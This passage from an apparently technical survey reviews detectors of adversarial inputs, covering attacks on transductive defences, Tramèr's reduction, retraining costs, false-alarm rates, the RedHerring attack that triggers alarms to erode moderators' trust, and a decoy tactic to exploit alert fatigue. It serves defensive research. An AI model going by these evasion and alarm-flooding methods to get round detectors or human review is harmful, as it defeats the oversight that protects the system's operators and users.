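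The most damaging result in the table is the middle setting, 8/255 with a weight of 1, where 86% of the images fooled the network. The AUROC over all the images was 0.67, so even if the other 14% contributed nothing, the AUROC for the successful ones could be at most 0.67 / 0.86, or 0.78. At that value, the same rough bell-curve estimate used for pNML implies that catching 95% of the successful images would mean rejecting about 71% of clean ones.

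The last column is more encouraging for the detector, because wrong answers on attacked images were less stable than right ones at every weight. Kalita and Singh conclude that, under this one attack, the attacker could fool the model or keep its answer stable but could rarely do both. That conclusion fits the results at the highest weight better than those at the middle one. They did not test a stronger attack and do not claim robustness.

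### When the detector retrains on the attack

All the detectors so far stay fixed while the attacker works on them. A transductive method trains on the test inputs, so changing an input also changes the model that will judge it. If U is the attacked batch and Γ(U) is the model that the defender trains after seeing it, the attacker wants

max over U of loss(Γ(U), U)

The attacker faces a nested optimization, because computing Γ(U) for a single candidate batch takes a full training run. A batch that fools the current model may fail against the model the defender trains on that batch. The defender can also choose a new random seed after the batch arrives, which the attacker can't know in advance.

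Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, asked whether this difficulty protects the defender or only defeats the usual tests. They designed an attack that seeks a single altered batch able to fool many of the models the defender might end up with, and so relies on transfer. They tried it on four methods that correct answers rather than reject inputs:

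- Runtime masking and cleansing retrains the model for each input on the 1,024 most similar images from a training set that includes attacked images.
- Defensive entropy minimization adjusts a few of the model's parameters to make its predictions on the test inputs more confident.
- Domain-adversarial training, which they borrowed from another field, trains a model whose features look alike for training and test images.
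- Fresh adversarial training trains a new model from a new random seed after the batch arrives. (Adversarial training means training on attacked images with their correct labels.)

The table shows accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, perturbed by up to 8/255. The middle columns give the accuracy under AutoAttack aimed at a fixed model and the lowest accuracy under any attack tested.

| Method | AutoAttack on a fixed model | Strongest attack | Ordinary fixed model for comparison |
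|---|---|---|---|
| Masking and cleansing, normal base model | 94.2% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Masking and cleansing, adversarially trained base model | 77.9% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| Entropy minimization, best of seven base models | 64.4% | 59.3% | 58.0% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.6% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Fresh adversarial training | 72.1% | 54.1% | 45.3% |

The nested problem mostly led evaluators to overestimate how robust the defenses were. The measured robustness of masking and cleansing fell from 94.2% to 8.0% without any change to the method, and on the adversarially trained base model it did worse than the base model alone. Entropy minimization added less than three percentage points on each of the seven base models.

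Fresh adversarial training is the exception, with a gain of about nine points. The gain seems to come from the secret seed, which forces the attacker to rely on transfer, as dropout did. Part of it may also come from a difference in the attacks, since AutoAttack was run directly on the fixed model but not on the retrained one.

### How URejectron fared

Chen and colleagues also tested URejectron, the variant of Rejectron that Goldwasser and her co-authors used in their own experiments. They used batches of German road sign images and attacked half of each batch. URejectron worked as intended against PGD images made on another model, but it accepted images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which caused many errors. When the harmless half of the batch was slightly brighter than usual, URejectron rejected all of it.

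Both failures make sense because the simplified version of Rejectron rejects whatever looks least like the training images. Brightening a road sign changes how the whole image looks, while a small adversarial change is barely visible. The failures don't contradict the theorem behind Rejectron, which assumes perfect training and far more data.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, attacked URejectron with a method designed for it and found that its robust accuracy was 72.1% on MNIST and 14.5% on CIFAR-10. These figures are for the setting that held up best against the attack. On CIFAR-10, that setting rejected no images, and the other settings had robust accuracy near zero. An adversarially trained classifier that never rejects anything reached 44.8%.

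Neither study attacked a method that trains models to contradict the base model's labels, such as a CDC, or one that tries every label, such as pNML. The results for URejectron are only a reason to doubt that those methods would withstand such attacks.

### Turning the reduction into a defence

Tramèr mainly used his theorem to question other people's detectors. Palumbo and colleagues used its reverse direction to build one, which they call TLDR. It has two steps:

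1. Train a model on attacked versions of the training images with their correct labels. At the same time, train it to give each test image and everything within ε of it the same label, whichever label the model currently predicts.
2. Reject any test image that has a differently labelled point within a small radius. PGD looks for such a point, since an exhaustive search is impossible.

In the theory, the radius is ε/3 rather than Tramèr's ε/2 because the proof relies on a weaker assumption about the classifier. Tramèr's proof needs a classifier that is correct everywhere within ε/2 of the clean image, but a model trained on an attacked batch is only known to be stable around the points it trained on.

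Suppose the budget is 9 steps and the attacker moves a pixel value from 100 to 109. A third of the way along is 103. Suppose also that the model gives a single label to everything within 3 steps of 103, which is the range from 100 to 106. This range includes the clean value, so the label is correct if the model labels the clean image correctly. The detector accepts 109 only if the model gives a single label to everything from 106 to 112. Both ranges include 106, so their labels must match, and the accepted answer is correct.

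For a class of models with VC dimension d, the resulting bound on the error is

(d log(2n) + log(1/δ)) / n

For d = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the bound is about 0.2%, compared with 5.4% for Rejectron. The improvement comes partly from limiting how far the attacker can move each image, which Rejectron's theorem doesn't do. For a linear classifier of CIFAR-10-sized images, the bound is still above 70%.

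The proof also has an acknowledged gap. The defender sees only 109 and doesn't know where the point at 103 lies, so the model has to be stable around every place that point could be. This amounts to being stable within the full ε of the attacked image. Such a model may not exist, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing.

TLDR had a robust accuracy of 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 while rejecting 20.8% of the inputs. This was measured with an extended version of the attack by Chen and colleagues that was also designed to avoid rejection. When the attack didn't aim to avoid rejection, accuracy was 85.3%, so testing only that version would have overstated robust accuracy by more than eleven points.

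Palumbo and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| | Trained on the test images | Not trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| With rejection | 73.9% | 72.5% |
| Without rejection | 51.6% | 51.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from rejection. Training on the test images added 1.4 points with rejection and nothing without it, and on MNIST it lowered robust accuracy in both cases. This is possibly because TLDR does the opposite of a CDC. If an attack has made the model classify a cat as a dog, TLDR trains the model to predict dog across the whole neighbourhood of the image, whereas a CDC would search for a different label. These results therefore provide little evidence about retraining that seeks disagreement.

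It is uncertain how much rejection helps. The paper's main comparison gives 63.4% for a fixed, adversarially trained model with rejection. A later comparison of attacks gives 45.8% for what is described as the same model under the same kind of attack, barely above the 44.8% without rejection.

### Does the reduction hold for a whole batch?

Palumbo and colleagues point out that TLDR passes Tramèr's check, because its 73.9% at 8/255 is below the 79% that the best classifier reached at 4/255. But Tramèr's theorem assumes that a detector is a fixed function of one input, and TLDR is not.

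The theorem still applies to some retraining methods. If training is deterministic, pNML's verdict depends only on the training data and the input. The search in step 2 of the reduction would then require retraining for every nearby image, which is even less feasible in practice but does not affect the proof.

With a batch method, the proof fails at the step where the search is guaranteed to find the clean image. The detector accepts the clean image when it is in the batch, but a model trained on the attacked version instead might reject it.

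Treating the whole batch as one input repairs the argument. Let r be the share of images that the method rejects in a clean batch. Let e be the largest share that it accepts with a wrong label in any batch where no image has moved by more than ε. Suppose the attacker has moved each image in a batch by at most ε/2. A new classifier searches all batches within ε/2 of that one, retrains on each, and keeps the one with the fewest rejections. The clean batch is one of the candidates, so the method rejects at most a share r of the chosen batch. By the triangle inequality, each image in the chosen batch is within ε of its clean version, so the method accepts at most a share e with a wrong label. The new classifier then guesses the labels of the rejected images, which gives it an error of at most e + r at ε/2.

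A batch detector that accepted wrong answers on at most 20% of images at 8/255 and rejected 5% of clean ones would imply a classifier with at most 25% errors at 4/255. This holds even if the detector uses a secret random seed, because the search can compare average rejections over all seeds. The 20% and 5% then become averages too.

The reduction still holds, but it produces a classifier that retrains on every batch. Fixed classifiers set the 79% record, so it isn't the right standard here. Theory also gives some reason to expect better results from retraining. In the bounds that Palumbo and colleagues compare, the amount of training data needed grows exponentially with the VC dimension for a fixed robust classifier, but only linearly for one that may use the test inputs. A batch detector that exceeded 79% would deserve suspicion, but less than a fixed detector with the same result.

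### How strong are the adaptive tests of 2026?

Two detectors from 2026 were tested against adaptive attacks. They are TriScore, the combined score by Gursoy and Mansard, and the consistency score by Kalita and Singh. Leong's result is non-adaptive because the strings were optimized against one safety classifier but not against the second one, which detected them.

The test of TriScore is the easier one to interpret. An attack that gets at least 86% of images past both the classifier and the detector shows that the detector fails against an attacker who knows about it, whether or not a better attack exists.

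An adaptive attack that mostly fails is strong evidence for a detector only if the attack itself was strong. Kalita and Singh used one objective and 20 steps on four CIFAR-10 networks. They report no detection rate at a fixed threshold, although Carlini and Wagner had recommended reporting the rate at 1% false alarms. The closest precedent is Carlini and Wagner's work on dropout, where their first attempt to fool the classifier and evade the detector together also did poorly, but their second nearly always succeeded.

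Tramèr's check is also a reason not to rely on the 9% success rate at 8/255 alone. The 86% success rate at the lower weight already shows that six mild edits do not make ordinarily trained networks about as robust as the best purpose-built classifiers are at half that budget, which is what the 9% rate would suggest.

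## What do these checks cost, and how many alarms are false?

Even a detector that withstood every adaptive attack would take computing time and flag some clean inputs. Both problems matter most for retraining methods, which repeat part of the training for each new input or batch.

### Counting the training runs

A confidence score needs no training beyond that of the base model. An ensemble of five needs four more networks, trained before any test input arrives. The Detectron trains up to five constrained disagreement classifiers (CDCs) for each batch, and its calibration repeats that procedure 100 times on normal data. Full predictive normalized maximum likelihood (pNML) retrains the network once per label for every input.

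The next table gives the totals for 1,000 inputs and ten classes, with the Detectron processing the inputs in batches of 50. The numbers of training passes are based on the CIFAR-10 settings used by Ginsberg and colleagues and by Bibas and colleagues. Both groups used 200 passes through the training data for the original training and at most ten for each retraining.

| Signal | Runs in advance | Runs for 1,000 inputs | Passes in advance | Passes for 1,000 inputs |
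|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble of five | 4 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Detectron | up to 500 | up to 100 | up to 5,000 | up to 1,000 |
| Full pNML | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

Checking one photograph with pNML takes 100 passes, half as many as training the network. Each pass requires less computation than an ordinary one because it updates only 37,504 weights near the end of the network.

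The Detectron may need far less training than these limits allow. In the experiment where ten training batches were enough to recognize a shift, each batch held 512 images, so the ten made up about a tenth of one pass.

The defender needs to repeat the upfront runs only after replacing the base model or, for the Detectron, changing the batch size or training settings. The other runs recur for as long as the system is in use.

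The papers report few running times, and Bibas and colleagues give none. Ginsberg and colleagues report that their boosted trees for heart disease took under five seconds to train. If training a CDC takes no longer, training five takes less than 25 seconds per batch, and the full calibration takes less than 42 minutes.

D3M, which samples alternative answers instead of retraining, needs only ordinary predictions once it is in use. Nguyen and colleagues report that the work before deployment took under 5 minutes for the heart-disease records, under 10 minutes for CIFAR-10 and under an hour for Camelyon17. These times probably exclude the search for good settings. Nguyen and colleagues say D3M is sensitive to its settings and that much of the work has shifted to this search.

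Extra processors can't remove all the delay. The ten pNML runs for an image can happen in parallel, but each still needs its ten passes. The Detectron must collect a full batch and then train its CDCs one after another. Both methods also need the training data wherever they run, which Nguyen and colleagues consider a serious obstacle when the data are private medical records.

### One attack in 10,000 inputs

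Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of clean inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags about 500 clean ones and catches 0.9 attacks on average. That is about 555 false alarms for each attack caught, so fewer than 0.2% of the alarms are real.

Let π be the share of inputs that are attacks, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

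πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

This equals one half when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which happens at

f = πt / (1 − π)

With π = 0.0001 and t = 0.9, f is 0.009%, or one false alarm in about 11,100 clean inputs. It would be difficult to check that a detector meets this target, because the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 would produce only 0.9 false alarms on average at that rate. A defender would need to test about 33,000 clean images without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than 0.009%.

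The detectors discussed so far fall far short of this. TriScore caught between 6% and 13% of attacked images at a 5% false-alarm rate. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, that means roughly 3,800 to 8,300 false alarms per attack caught. Leong's check on text did much better. It used GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model, as the second opinion on a safety classifier, and flagged 83.7% of 49 adversarial prompts and 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones. At the same attack rate, that would still be about 84 false alarms per attack caught.

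AUROC doesn't measure how many alarms are false, because it compares one attacked input with one clean input, however rare attacks are in practice. It also averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. False-positive rates below 0.009% contribute at most 0.00009 to the AUROC, so a detector could miss every attack at those rates and still have an AUROC of 0.999.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different false alarm rates. Consider two hypothetical detectors, each with an AUROC of 0.95. The first scores 90% of attacks above every clean input and ranks the other 10% no better than chance, so it can catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms. The second scores 5% of clean inputs above every attack and ranks everything else correctly, so it can't catch any attacks without flagging at least 500 of every 10,000 clean inputs.

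Testing whole batches doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. If one input in 10,000 is an attack and each batch holds 50 inputs, about one batch in 200 contains an attack. In the earlier invented example, a clean batch raised an alarm 3% of the time and a batch with one attacked image 5% of the time. At those rates, there would be roughly 120 false alarms for each real one, and the operator would have to examine 50 inputs after each alarm.

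Even if the test caught 90% of attacked batches, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.45% for half of its alarms to be real. The Detectron's usual 100 calibration rounds can't set a threshold that strict, because even the highest of 100 normal results corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 1%. A defender who wanted fewer false alarms would have to run more calibration rounds.

### Clean inputs that look suspicious

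False alarms are more likely on clean inputs that resemble few training examples. Suppose a classifier has seen thousands of furry cats and only two hairless ones. A CDC can relabel a new photograph of a hairless cat without losing much accuracy on other photographs, and pNML can probably fit the label "dog" to it more easily than to an ordinary cat. The high score is justified in that the training data contain little information about such cats, but it is a false alarm because nobody has tampered with the photograph.

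In tests by Bibas and colleagues, nearly all predictions with a regret score below 0.23 were right, but about 30% of the clean test images scored above that. Judging by the model's overall accuracy, it classified about three in four of those images correctly, so a defender who rejected them all would lose many correct predictions.

The unusual inputs may also come from a particular group of people. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, and the Detectron quickly raised an alarm when given photographs of people who weren't light-skinned. A warning that the model may not work for them is useful, but treating their photographs as attacks would be wrong and unfair. Ginsberg and colleagues worry that, instead of collecting better data, practitioners might respond by not using the model for such groups, who would then get worse service.

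Changes in ordinary traffic have a similar effect. Leong tested a monitor that compares a safety classifier's recent scores with its scores in normal use, and used 50 normal streams to set the threshold so that about 3% of normal streams would trigger it. The measured rate ranged from 2.0% for one classifier to 9.5% for another. On mixed production traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic. The 2.0% and 9.5% figures are uncertain because Leong had used some prompts for both calibration and testing.

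An alarm from any of these methods is therefore a reason to doubt the answer, but only weak evidence that someone altered the input. It justifies asking a person to label the photograph, but not blocking a user's account.

### Attacks that aim to cause an alarm

An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) studied a website where a classifier screens posts, a detector checks the posts that pass, and a human moderator reviews those the detector flags. The attacker can query both models and see their scores. The attack adds words to a text that set off the detector without changing the text's meaning or the classifier's correct label. A moderator who sees a correct label and an alarm may conclude that the detector is unreliable.

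Rusert tested four datasets: news articles sorted by topic (AG News) and three sets of film reviews labelled positive or negative (IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2). The three detectors all work from the classifier's own responses:

- WDR looks at how the classifier's output changes when each word is removed.
- FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and raises an alarm if the classifier's confidence drops.
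- UAPAD adds a fixed disturbance and raises an alarm if the label changes.

The table gives the share of texts that each detector flagged, averaged over twelve combinations of dataset and classifier. These rates follow from the detection accuracies that Rusert reports. (A separate table of false-positive rates in the paper mostly repeats the drops in accuracy.)

| Detector | Untouched texts flagged | RedHerring texts flagged |
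|---|---|---|
| WDR | 25% | 63% |
| FGWS | 17% | 80% |
| UAPAD | 23% | 62% |

The classifiers became more accurate under attack, by about 3 points in the tests against WDR and 8 in the others, because the attack discards any word that would cause a mistake but can keep words that help the classifier. In one test on 1,000 news articles, FGWS flagged 685, and the classifier had labelled 673 of those correctly. Detection accuracy fell by more than 50 points on the two sets of short reviews, which average about 20 words, and by about 40 points or less on the longer texts.

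It is debatable whether these alarms are false, since someone did alter the texts. Rusert counts them as errors because the classifier was right, but under Tramèr's definition only the rejection of a clean input is a false alarm. A detector could therefore have a perfect score under that definition and still send moderators thousands of harmless posts to read.

Rusert also showed three people each text with the classifier's and the detector's labels, and asked them to judge whether an attack was under way. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 87% of untouched texts, 67% of texts from an ordinary attack and 41% of RedHerring texts. There were only 40 texts of each kind, and the three people often disagreed. The study measured agreement on individual texts, so it doesn't directly show that people came to trust the detector less over time.

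Operators would have good reason to ignore alarms, though, even without RedHerring. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, an operator who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99.8% of the time. If each alarm took one minute to check (an invented figure), finding one attack would take more than nine hours. Nguyen and colleagues raise the same concern about alert fatigue when they discuss small batches, which give noisier results. An attacker could exploit alert fatigue by sending harmless decoys until the operator stops checking alarms, then sending the real attack.

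Rusert's proposed defence ignores an alarm when the classifier's confidence is above a set limit. With a limit of about 0.9, FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring news articles rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, while its detection of ordinary attacks fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. The defence assumes that real attacks leave the classifier with low confidence, so it would ignore alarms about an attack that pushes confidence above the limit, as PGD often does with images. Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts helped less. In three tests on Rotten Tomatoes, its accuracy under a new attack rose from 3–11% to 12–16%.

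Rusert didn't test ensembles or retraining methods, but they may have the same weakness. An altered image can trigger a CDC if it is easy to contradict, as images just short of the decision boundary probably are. An attacker could also overload full pNML with ordinary photographs, because it requires ten training runs for every image, whether or not the image raises an alarm.

### Uses that can bear the cost and delay

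Retraining suits decisions that can wait. For example, a hospital could collect a day's scans and test them overnight. Nguyen and colleagues suggest logging D3M's alerts for a committee to review periodically. Ginsberg and colleagues argue that the extra computation is justified where a mistake would be serious, as in healthcare or the justice system.

An audit after a suspected incident has a further advantage, because attacks are no longer rare among the inputs under review. Suppose investigators have 1,000 logged inputs and reason to believe that 100 are attacks. The detector with 90% detection and 5% false alarms would catch 90 attacks and flag 45 clean inputs, so two-thirds of its alarms would be real. Full pNML would need 10,000 short training runs, which may be feasible for a single audit. Because the audit comes after the system has acted, it helps most where someone can still reverse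 the decision, for example by taking down a post.

A self-driving car has to react to a road sign in a fraction of a second, so it can't retrain a model on the image or ask a person about every alarm. Screening prompts for a chatbot is nearly as demanding, since users expect an immediate reply. Confidence scores and ensembles trained in advance are fast enough for such uses, but they have the weaknesses that made retraining attractive.

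A defender could run a fast check on every input and retrain only for the inputs it flags. If the first check flags 5% of inputs, pNML would need about 5,000 runs per 10,000 inputs instead of 100,000. If the second check then flagged 5% of the clean inputs that reached it, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.25%. The actual rate would probably be higher, because an unusual clean input is likely to trigger both checks. Attacks that the first check misses never reach the retraining stage, and if that check flags low-confidence predictions, it will miss the attacks that the model classifies most confidently.
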